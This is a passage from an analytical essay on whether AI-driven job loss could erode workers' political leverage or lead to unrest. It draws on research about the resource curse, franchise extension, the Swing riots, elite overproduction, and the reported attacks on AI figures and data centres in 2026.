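Writers who borrow the analogy sometimes miss this variety. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine's own example, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weak for another reason. The country has an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals, and nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day, but it has also been through long and terrible wars. War closes farms and factories, and mining may be all that is left. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, describes research by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte that supports this reading. They found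 that conflict and poor institutions make countries dependent on resources, while resource abundance tends to go with faster growth and better institutions.

The evidence about political freedom is stronger, at least for oil. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. He also linked it to the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions.

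Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute the claim that relying on natural resources makes countries more authoritarian. Much of the earlier research compared different countries at about the same time. Saudi Arabia has more oil than Denmark and less democracy, but the two countries also differ in history, religion and neighbours, any of which might explain the gap. Haber and Menaldo therefore tracked each country over long periods, and did not find that countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on resources.

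Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data, which go back to 1800. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries, which in the 1970s captured profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If this is right, oil does political damage when the money reaches the ruler. A poor country whose AI services all came from California would collect little of the profit, so its government would still depend on taxing its own people, who might have little left to tax.

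This dispute is mostly about whether dictatorships survive. Workers in Germany or Japan would want to know whether a working democracy decays when its government no longer needs their taxes, and oil states offer much less evidence on that. The usual example is Norway, which put its oil money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials and an active press since 1905, more than sixty years before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

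These findings suggest that good institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place first. They are less reassuring about full automation, because the Norwegian state has always needed its citizens. Oil brings in less than a third of its revenue by Drago and Laine's figure, and most adults work and pay taxes. Even a Gulf monarchy needs people to staff its ministries and its army. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because oil states still need people, and because oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to prepare their people for other work.

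### Why elites shared power

Oman's rulers had little financial reason to build clinics, so the first of Drago and Laine's two reasons does not explain why they did. Eibl and Hertog think the rulers feared revolt, which is the second reason. Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion in the south of the country.

Economists have used the same idea to explain how ordinary Europeans got the vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote because they feared revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise of redistribution. The elites did this even though poorer voters would predictably tax the rich.

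In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. The poor can overthrow the rich and divide the economy among themselves, but the fighting destroys part of it. Suppose output averages 100 per person, 80 percent of people are poor, and each poor person earns 40. If half of output survives a revolution, an average of 50 per person remains. Dividing it among only the poor gives each of them 62.5, so they would gain by revolting.

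The rich could try to prevent a revolution by handing over money. But the poor can organise one only at certain moments, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war, and they know the rich have no reason to keep paying once the moment has passed. One good year followed by decades at 40 is worse for the poor than 62.5 every year, so they revolt despite the payment. Extending the vote prevents the revolution, because the poor majority can then set taxes in every later year.

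Oddly, the model implies that the rich don't need to extend the vote if the poor are so well organised that they threaten revolution almost constantly. The rich then expect to have to keep paying, so the poor can believe a promise of money. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state while its landed elite kept control, whereas Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the vote.

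British politicians sometimes said they were extending the vote to avoid revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the electoral reform of 1832, told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". His reform followed two decades of riots and still left about 23 million people without a vote. The next reform, in 1867, came a year after riots in London's Hyde Park and enlarged the electorate from 1.4 to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product that year to nearly 19 percent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also played a part, especially in extending the vote to women.

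The theory is hard to test because nobody can directly measure how frightened a government was. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, instead looked at revolutions in other countries. A king who reads that a neighbour has lost his throne will probably worry more about his own, even if nothing has changed at home. They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 largest in their main analysis. Each additional event was associated with a two-point rise in the percentage of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with a 75 percent increase in the odds of a reform. For a country with a 5 percent chance of reform in an ordinary year, that increase would raise the chance to a little over 8 percent.

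Countries that were ready for reform anyway might also have been more exposed to revolutions abroad. Aidt and Jensen calculate that such hidden differences would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as everything they measured to explain away the whole result. Aidt, Leon and colleagues' *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports similar results for riots that followed droughts in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. They also quote the economist Roger Congleton's objection that legislatures passed nearly all the European reforms under existing constitutional rules, and that plenty of large demonstrations achieved nothing. They reply that a threat leads to reform only if a country was already close to it. It is less certain that votes then brought redistribution. Aidt's *Democratization and the Size of Government* found that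 Western European governments spent more per head where more people could vote, but with large differences between countries and some doubt about cause and effect.

Aidt and Jensen include repression in their model, an option that matters a great deal for AI. Frightened rulers can repress people instead of giving them the vote, and they do so whenever they would lose less from repression than from democracy.

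### A simplified version of the threat

The following formula is a simplification and comes from neither paper. Citizens put up with the existing order as long as

*w* + *T* ≥ *p*(1 − *d*)*y* − *c*.

A citizen has no reason to revolt if the wage *w* plus any transfer *T* from the state is at least as much as revolt is worth, or *w* + *T* ≥ *p*(1 − *d*)*y* − *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the revolt succeeds, *d* is the share of output it destroys, *y* is output per head and *c* is what a person loses by taking part. A failed revolt yields nothing. With *y* = 100, *d* = 0.4, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 5, revolt is worth 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 25. If a citizen earns 25, the rulers need not pay a transfer. If the wage drops to zero, they have to pay 25 to prevent a revolt.

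| Situation | Wage | Value of revolt | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have work | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Wages disappear | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Wages disappear, and automated security cuts *p* to 0.05 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| The same, but people have nothing to lose (*c* = 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The same as the third row, but output is four times as high | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Citizens who lose their jobs in this example do not become poorer, because a transfer replaces their full wage (second row). They end up with nothing only when they lose both the wage and the ability to threaten. The formula gives more weight to losing the ability to threaten, though people worried about AI and jobs usually focus on the lost wage.

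The last two rows are reasons not to treat the zero in the third row as inevitable. People who expect to starve have very little to lose by revolting, and they have more to gain in a richer economy. But the transfers are small in both cases. In the last row, rulers of an economy that produces 400 per head prevent a revolt by transferring only 7.

The formula treats citizens as if they acted together, though each would prefer that others took the risk. It also leaves out elections and assumes that rulers know exactly how angry people are, but real governments misjudge this, sometimes fatally.

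### Strikes, police and armies

The drop in *p* from 0.5 to 0.05 is an assumption, and the argument depends on whether AI could cause it. The blogger Fernando Borretti gives reasons to think it could in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*. Today, he writes, truck drivers can halt an economy, police officers can stand back and let a crowd bring down a government, and soldiers can mutiny. Even rich, well-armed rulers depend on people who could refuse to cooperate. In his account, a group has political power if it can coordinate and can either fight or withhold work that others need.

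Medieval peasants grew all the food but were scattered and illiterate, so they could rarely act together. Soviet citizens could read and did all the work, but the state watched and censored every means of communication. He argues that AI could take away both people's work and their ability to coordinate. Surveillance has always been limited by the number of people available to read letters, but a state with cheap AI could in effect assign a skilled analyst to every citizen.

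Borretti thinks people would lose power even if everyone still had a job, because very little would happen if the world's podcasters and personal chefs went on strike. Restrepo expects people to keep supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. The people who do it could earn a decent wage, as the more hopeful forecasts predict, and still have nothing to gain by striking.

An obvious objection is that rich countries have been moving into services for decades without becoming dictatorships. Borretti answers that although services make up about four-fifths of the French economy, workers in the other fifth can still bring the country to a halt, and everyone else benefits from their leverage. He admits that he doesn't much like this answer because it is hard to falsify. It implies that democracy could look healthy until machines took over the last vital jobs.

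Carvalho summarises research by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest. A second paper by the same four economists finds that China exports the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. This evidence directly supports the claim that AI makes repression easier, but it comes from a state that already had a large police force and strict censorship. Facial recognition makes the police more effective, but officers still have to arrest the protesters it identifies, and they can refuse.

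Such refusals have sometimes decided revolutions. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had fired on demonstrators one day mutinied the next, most of the garrison joined them, and the tsar abdicated within the week. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but he went to prison and other units cleared the streets. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. Some of that correlation must exist because soldiers are readier to desert a government that is already losing. Still, a ruler who can't be sure the troops will obey has a reason for restraint that reliable armed drones would remove.

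The need for soldiers has also given ordinary people leverage for long periods. The Intelligence Curse describes research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and as armies grew, power spread and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could have the opposite effect. They could also make wars easier to start. Grey and Segerie point out that the prospect of dead soldiers is a political barrier to war.

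Machines would have to replace more than the soldiers, however. Drones have to be built, fuelled and repaired, and as long as people do any of that work, they can refuse to do it. A ruler might need only a few thousand such workers and could pay them well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", who defend the system because their livelihoods depend on AI companies. But it also criticises an account of gradual AI risk for assuming that AI-enhanced security would hold off a revolution, and for paying too little attention to how people organise against a threat. Protesters would have AI too, unless the government could keep it from them. No state has yet put its police and army largely in the hands of machines, so any value of *p* is a guess.

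### Whether votes and goodwill could last

Democracies pay pensions even when citizens don't threaten revolt. OECD countries spend roughly 8 percent of their national income on public pensions, though most recipients have stopped working and few could take part in a revolt. They get the money because they vote, they have a legal claim to it, and most people think they should have it. Borretti lists this kind of inertia first among the reasons he might be wrong, and says retired people are the most powerful group in every Western country. But some of their power comes from the support of working people who love them and expect to be old themselves one day. If almost nobody worked, people without jobs would have no such group to support them.

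In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, votes are so valuable because elites cannot take them back. The two economists assume this because people are hard to exclude once they have the vote and parties to represent them. If the assumption holds under full automation, workers could lose every other form of leverage and still set taxes. But it has not always held in the past. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848 and took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850. Aidt and Jensen list Italy, Austria, Spain, Portugal and Germany among the countries where democracy collapsed between the world wars. Most of these democracies were young, which fits the evidence from oil states that old institutions hold up better.

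Differences among today's democracies also suggest that elites redistribute not only out of fear. Ova (2026), an independent researcher, argues in the preprint *Crisis without Collapse* that elites redistribute exactly as much as the threat of revolt requires. Ova compares countries by their Gini coefficients, which run from 0 if everyone has the same income to 1 if one person has it all. Before taxes and transfers, the United States, Britain and Finland had almost the same coefficient in 2019, between 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and transfers, it was 0.395 in the United States, 0.366 in Britain and 0.273 in Finland. If the threat of revolt alone explained this difference, the Finnish poor would have to pose a much greater threat than the American poor, which is hard to believe. Parties, unions and ideas about fairness seem more likely to explain the gap.

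Workers could also keep the vote but lose much of their influence over policy. AI makes political persuasion cheaper, and *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion. In the model, the elite benefits from a divided public because a small shift in opinion is then enough to change the majority, and it moves the public towards division faster as persuasion gets cheaper. With two competing elites, cheaper persuasion can increase or reduce division, so political competition offers some protection. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that AI firms can also use their money and expertise to narrow any tax aimed at them, while the people who would benefit from the tax are numerous and scattered. Firms can also move data centres and reported profits to countries with lower taxes.

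Some people therefore argue for acting early. Under the token tax proposal, governments would pass the taxes before they lose the incentive to do so, while workers still have bargaining power. Norway's history gives this some support, since Norway built its institutions before it found oil.

Altruism might be enough if helping people became very cheap. Suppose output is $60,000 per person and a basic living costs $15,000. Supporting everyone would take a quarter of output. If the cost of living stayed the same, it would take 2.5 percent after output rose tenfold and 0.25 percent after it rose a hundredfold. In 2024, rich donor countries gave 0.33 percent of their combined national income in foreign aid, much of it to people who had no leverage over them. The same generosity in the hundredfold economy would cover a basic living for everyone. Such a low cost would also weaken Drago and Laine's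 point about rival states, because a country that spent 0.25 percent of its income on supporting its citizens would hardly fall behind.

The calculation assumes that the cost of living stays the same, but competition for land and energy could raise it. It also assumes that the owners of the wealth would be about as generous as today's donor countries. Most voters in those countries still have jobs, and the countries have cut aid when budgets were tight. Equatorial Guinea could have afforded clinics many times over, but its rulers didn't build them. People who did receive such support might live comfortably, but they couldn't make a later government continue it.

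## Whether job loss could lead to mass unrest and political violence

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, fear of revolution makes rulers share what they have, so workers gain without revolting. An actual revolt is dangerous for nearly everyone. Soldiers shoot rioters, courts imprison them, and people who stayed at home may run short of food and medicine. Owners are exposed too, because data centres can't be hidden and executives' addresses are often easy to find. Unrest caused by job loss could harm owners even if their machines worked perfectly and they sold everything they made.

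### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

English farm labourers in the early nineteenth century earned up to half of their winter income by beating grain out of its husks with hand flails. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began rioting. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties, many of them in the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing.

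Historians have blamed the riots on threshing machines, but also on a poor harvest, the loss of common land and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the machines' effect. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, added machines listed in agricultural surveys, and compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of parishes with at least one.

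That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, and parishes with machines may have been restless for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, which farmers seldom grew on Britain's heavy clay, so parishes there had fewer machines. Those parishes also had fewer riots in 1830, although they had been no calmer than other parishes before then.

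By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots. That is implausibly high, since the average parish had 0.3 riots, but many machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them. If only about one machine in nine was recorded, each actual machine would account for roughly 0.7 riots.

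The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, presumably because labourers near a town could look for work there. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to keep a cow. Caprettini and Voth couldn't use the soil method for these comparisons, and they call them suggestive. The comparisons matter for AI because full automation would take away the jobs in town as well.

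Caprettini and Voth describe the Swing riots as the largest wave of unrest in English history, but the riots were far from a catastrophe. The rioters are not known to have killed anyone. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The government carried out 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia. Labourers therefore suffered much more from the state's response than farmers did from the riots. The riots did slow the spread of threshing machines, however. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), by the terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, cites research finding that they spread more slowly in the counties where rioters had broken them.

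### Robots, imports and votes

The Swing rioters could not vote, but displaced workers in modern democracies have mostly responded by voting. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in American labour markets with more industrial robots, even after they allowed for trade and other influences. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 Western European countries and found that people whose work was more exposed to robots were more likely to vote for the radical right.

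Competition from imports had similar effects. The Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* puts American job losses from China's entry into world trade at perhaps two million between 1999 and 2011, no more than American employers lay off in a typical month. Yet this "China shock" helped to elect Trump and led to the highest tariffs since the 1930s. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that places exposed to Chinese imports moved away from political moderates, with mostly white areas moving towards conservative Republicans and mostly non-white areas towards liberal Democrats.

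Frey's group estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if the use of robots had not grown in the years before the election. Autor's group estimated that the same three states would have done so if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Both could be right, because Trump won those states by about 78,000 votes combined, and changing one voter's mind in a hundred would have reversed the result. The studies are good evidence that displacement shifts some votes, but the election was so close that its outcome is weak evidence of how large the shift is.

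Higher tariffs raise prices and strain alliances, but these harms are far from catastrophic. Tariffs also may not help displaced workers. Autor and colleagues found that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 did not increase employment in the industries they protected, though they won Trump votes where those industries were located.

Voting can still lead to catastrophe, as it did in Germany. Between 1928 and 1932, unemployment there rose from under 1.5 million to more than 5 million, and the Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3 percent to 37 percent. But the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues found that the unemployed tended to turn to the Communists. The Nazis gained more from people such as shopkeepers and independent craftsmen, who had become poorer in the slump but were in little danger of unemployment. Noam Gidron and Peter Hall's research on recent elections, which Veilleux-Lepage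 cites, similarly finds that a sense of declining status predicts support for the radical right better than material circumstances do.

The severity of job loss does not determine its political effects. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and the United States remained a democracy. Some people who lose their work withdraw from politics. When the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed in 1929 and 1930, most families lost their income. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village and found resignation rather than the revolt many socialists would have expected. Villagers dropped out of political organisations, and library borrowing fell by about half even though people had more time to read.

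### Why displaced professionals might be more dangerous

Marienthal is consistent with the views of Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study why societies break down. He points out that when cars and tractors replaced most of America's horses, the horses had no social power to resist. Displaced labourers have some, but he thinks they don't make revolutions by themselves. They need leaders and organisation, which come from a *counter-elite* of educated, ambitious people who expected a high position, failed to get one and turned against the system.

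Turchin calls the underlying problem *elite overproduction*, meaning that a society has more people qualified for high positions than it has positions for them. If 120 people compete for 100 places, 20 miss out. If AI then removes a quarter of the places, 45 miss out, more than twice as many. Earlier machines mostly replaced manual and routine work, but AI can do much of what graduates do. Anastasopoulos, interviewed by the European Center for Populism Studies, likewise suggests that AI could bring highly skilled workers into populist movements that used to recruit mainly from industrial labour.

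Turchin worries most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. About a quarter of reported starting salaries for law graduates are around $190,000 and about half are around $60,000, with almost none in between. Many graduates on the lower salaries owe $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work. He notes that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers, and expects a "huge destabilizing shock" within about a decade.

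Some evidence suggests that blocked careers can radicalise educated people. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers made up about 45 percent of the Islamist militants whose university subject they could establish, far above engineers' share of graduates. Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good jobs, was an exception. Hong Xiuquan repeatedly failed China's civil-service examinations before he led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, one of the deadliest civil wars in history, in which 20 million or more people died, largely from hunger and disease. No recorded unrest among displaced labourers has killed nearly as many people.

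But many people fail examinations without starting a war. Turchin's list of lawyers, which includes Abraham Lincoln, who put down a rebellion, is weak evidence for a similar reason. Lawyers are common among politicians of every kind, so they will also be common among revolutionaries.

Universities and students can also adjust. First-year enrolment at American law schools fell from about 52,000 in 2010 to about 37,000 in 2015, after the job market for lawyers weakened. Turchin's count of lawyers stops just before that fall. When a reader commented on his post that the salary figures were old too, he replied that more recent data still showed two groups, with the high earners fewer and better paid. Adjusting enrolment takes years, though, and doesn't help people who already have a degree and student debt.

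Turchin's historical data are also open to question. He writes that the usual result of elite overproduction is "a revolution or a civil war, or both", and cites Seshat, a database of past societies that he helped to found. In 2021, he and his co-authors retracted a paper in *Nature* that had used Seshat to study religion, after critics showed that it had treated missing information about belief in moralising gods as evidence that people had no such belief. They later published a revised analysis. The error doesn't directly affect his theory of revolutions, but it shows how much such results can depend on how researchers fill gaps in the record. Turchin did forecast in 2010 that political instability in the United States would grow in the years around 2020, and many people think he was right, but one successful forecast with a window of several years is modest support for a general theory.

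Another reader objected that America has no large cohort of angry young people and no revolutionary story to unite them. Turchin agreed about the age structure but said it was not the main cause of instability. On the need for a unifying story, the sociologist Jack Goldstone, whose work on revolutions Turchin cites, has conceded that he understated ideology's role in starting revolutions. He wrote that people also need to believe that their rulers are unjust and that change could succeed.

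Displaced professionals also have less need of violence than farm labourers did in 1830, because they can vote, lobby, sue and write for newspapers. The Hindustan Times article argues that even a small number of white-collar lay-offs could provoke a backlash, because office workers have more political influence than the factory workers who lost out to China. That reasoning suggests the backlash would most likely be legislation, though the article also says severe disruption could lead to "widespread unrest, even revolution".

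### Attacks and protests in 2026

In September 2025, the risk consultancy RANE forecast in *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025) that AI would very likely cause political violence in the coming years. Only a few minor attacks had occurred by then, but several more serious ones followed in April 2026. The details in the table come from Veilleux-Lepage and from *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

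| Event in April 2026 | Apparent grievance | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| On April 6, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep | A $500 million data centre that Gibson supported; a note read "No Data Centers" | No known arrest by late October |
| On April 10, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco; the suspect then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down | Human extinction, according to the suspect's writings | Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, pleaded not guilty |
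| On April 12, police arrested two people over a shot fired near Altman's house | Unknown | Arrested on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm |
| A fire did an estimated $500 million of damage to a warehouse in Ontario, California | Low pay | Prosecutors accused a warehouse worker, Chamel Abdulkarim |

Exame reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, studied the attacks on Gibson's and Altman's homes, in which nobody died. The researchers concluded that both attacks met their definition of terrorism, but they found no connection between the attackers and no organised campaign.

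None of the suspects is known to have lost a job to AI. Gibson's constituents had objected to the data centre's pollution and its use of water and electricity. Moreno-Gama wrote about extinction, and The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns* reports that his lawyer and parents say he was in a mental health crisis. PauseAI, which campaigns peacefully for a halt to AI development, said he had posted on its public server but was never a member. Abdulkarim complained about wages, and Veilleux-Lepage says his was not strictly an AI case. The attacks are evidence that people are willing to use violence against the AI industry, but not that job loss makes them do it. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* argues that AI is producing a distinct anti-technology worldview that can lead to violence by itself, but this claim is hard to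 judge from so few attackers with such different complaints.

Veilleux-Lepage offers a theory of how displacement could lead to violence later. If software replaces a worker, it may be impossible to name anyone who decided that she should lose her job. He calls this the *accountability gap*, and argues that she may then direct her anger at visible targets, such as a chief executive, a local councillor or a data centre. Laws and retraining schemes take years to change, so people may conclude that no legitimate remedy exists. As executives hire more guards, attackers may target people without them. He also expects some displaced workers to be dangerous because they know the buildings where they used to work.

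He says this is a framework for research, not a prediction. He also raises the most obvious objection, which is that hundreds of millions of people feel anxious or angry about AI, but fewer than a handful had allegedly attacked anyone over it when he wrote. He answers that widespread grievance is necessary for such violence but not sufficient. That may be true, but hundreds of millions of people already have this grievance, so it gives little idea of how much violence to expect if their number doubles.

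Veilleux-Lepage told The National (2026) that technology executives' language, together with the prospect of unemployment, leaves some people feeling that violence is their only recourse. The Week's *AI* reports that some social media users called Moreno-Gama a hero and compared him to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors have charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. In an Emerson College poll taken shortly after that killing, 41 percent of voters under 30 called it at least somewhat acceptable. Calling a killing acceptable in a poll is very different from taking part in violence, but a militant group with that much sympathy would find it easier to hide and recruit.

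Most opposition to AI has gone through ordinary politics, often successfully. Data Center Watch, which Veilleux-Lepage cites, counted $98 billion of data centre projects that opponents blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed local politicians who had approved a data centre. Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) reports that more than 500 local governments had restricted data centres by August 2026. It also reports that a township treasurer in Michigan resigned in tears after death threats. Wilkins's *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (September 2026) reports that protesters wrecked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. By Veilleux-Lepage's reasoning, the peaceful victories should make violence less likely, because people who can stop a data centre at a council meeting have a legitimate remedy.

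At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, JPMorgan chief executive Jamie Dimon made the best-known prediction of unrest from job loss itself. Computer Weekly's *JPMorgan CEO urges slowdown of AI roll-out to ‘save society’* reports that he imagined driverless vehicles replacing two million American truck drivers at once, leaving people who had earned $150,000 a year in jobs that paid $25,000. "You will have civil unrest," he said, "so phase it in." He suggested retraining, income support and help with moving, and agreed with his interviewer that similar American programmes had been badly run in the past.

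Median pay for drivers of heavy trucks was about $57,000 in 2024, according to the Labor Department, far less than $150,000. Dimon's scenario otherwise resembles the one case in which researchers have clearly linked machines to riots. In both, workers in a large occupation quickly lose their main income and have few comparable jobs nearby. But Dimon was giving an opinion, and no modern country has gone through what he described.

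Violence could grow well beyond the scale of April 2026 without threatening a state. Veilleux-Lepage attributes 239 significant arsons or bombings between 1995 and 2010 to the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmentalist movement, but few Americans noticed any effect on their lives.

### When a weakened state faces another crisis

Unrest could do more damage indirectly, by leaving a government unable to deal with something worse. The Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) develops this argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He uses *polycrisis* to mean a set of harms that make one another worse, so that together they do more damage than they would separately.

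In a hypothetical example, a pandemic would kill one million people in a well-run country, and a year of riots would kill 1,000. If the riots close clinics and drive away vaccination teams, the pandemic might kill three million. The combination would cause about two million extra deaths, but anyone who counted only the people killed in the riots would think the riots were a minor problem.

In a scenario Bales calls the undermining of the social contract, AI raises unemployment and inequality. More people then compete for elite positions, both to escape relative poverty and to gain some power. Those who fail try to overthrow the people in charge, with support from a public alienated by inequality. Constant conflict and occasional coup attempts weaken the government, leaving it less able to cope with AI's other harms, such as cyberattacks or easier access to biological weapons. Rich people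 might be slow to help, because private hospitals and gated communities would protect them from much of the damage.

There is good evidence that conflict makes other emergencies worse. Two Ebola outbreaks began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. The first, in a fairly peaceful western province, killed 33 people and lasted less than three months. The second was in the east, where armed groups attacked treatment centres and many people distrusted the authorities. It lasted nearly two years and killed more than 2,200 people, although health workers had an effective vaccine in both outbreaks. The east is also more densely populated, so conflict does not explain the whole difference.

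There is much less evidence that job loss would weaken governments in this way. Bales bases the claim on Turchin and on a similar account by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, so doubts about Turchin's method apply here too. Governments also often survive unrest with their powers intact. Britain was not noticeably weaker after the Swing riots, and most of the European governments that faced revolutions in 1848 were back in control by the end of 1849. A global catastrophe would probably require many states to weaken at the same time. AI could make that more likely, because companies around the world can adopt the same software within months.

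Bales deliberately models only how things could go wrong, though he notes that some interactions would help, as when an accident leads to better regulation. AI could also make governments more capable. He argues that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely, and he calls the last step, from polycrisis to the permanent loss of humanity's potential, speculative. But his argument needs relatively weak assumptions about technology. He assumes that power starts out divided among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for humans to follow, and that no AI system tries to conquer the world.

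### Unrest as a way to stop dangerous AI

Some people who fear AI itself see unrest over jobs as an opportunity. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that anger about job loss could bring about an international ban on research into the most advanced AI. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne had suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that accidents are unpredictable, that companies can dismiss them as technical faults, and that a truly dangerous system might give no warning.

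Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss than the risk of losing control of AI, and many more people would care about it. Unions already have members, money and links across borders, and small businesses threatened by AI might join them. Workers would demand a freeze on AI to protect their jobs, which would also protect humanity from systems it couldn't control.

The plan works only if displacement is fast. If it is slow, Sterri and Skjelbred argue, governments can defuse discontent with small concessions, and people who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Campaigners might therefore have to support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that would soften its effects, such as a basic income. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is "ethically dubious", but argue that society already lets firms replace workers when it is profitable. The comparison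 is weak because this strategy depends on displaced workers suffering, while a firm's decision to automate does not. The Pennsylvania and Swedish studies found that some displaced workers die early.

The strategy could also produce the disasters it is meant to prevent. Sterri and Skjelbred say that skilled, unemployed people might misuse AI to commit atrocities, voters might turn to authoritarian leaders who would refuse to cooperate on a ban, and tension between countries might raise the risk of nuclear war. They say campaigners would have to allow enough automation to alarm workers but not so much that society falls into chaos or dictatorship. Nobody knows how to control unrest that precisely. Campaigners who had encouraged job loss would also lose workers' trust if anyone found out, and the idea has already been published in a journal.

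AI might also become dangerous before it displaces many workers, since companies can build a powerful system faster than the economy can adopt it. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will stop paying for ever larger systems unless earlier ones make money, which requires businesses to use them. This is reasonable if investors want early profits, but they have often funded technology companies through many years of losses.

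Veilleux-Lepage gives almost the opposite advice. He cites the sociologist Dieter Rucht, who studied protests against nuclear power and found that governments avoided the worst violence when they talked to opponents early and made concessions, while repression made movements more extreme. If that holds for AI, helping displaced workers promptly would reduce both the danger to everyone and the pressure for a ban.

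Unions have already won some limits on automation without riots. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from making them use AI. Dockworkers closed ports on the American east and Gulf coasts for three days in October 2024, and their next contract kept out fully automated equipment. These agreements restrict how employers in one industry use machines, but not what AI companies can develop. Both groups also struck while employers still needed them. Sterri and Skjelbred want the movement to peak once displacement is widespread, when its angriest members would have no jobs to strike from and would have to rely on votes and protests.

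## How owners could lose their customers

Displaced workers will buy less even if they never strike or riot. Workers spend their wages at other firms, so if most firms replaced their workers at about the same time, each would cut its costs but all of them could lose sales. Economists call the idea that an economy can run short of buyers *underconsumption*, and Jean de Sismondi and Thomas Malthus argued for it around 1820.

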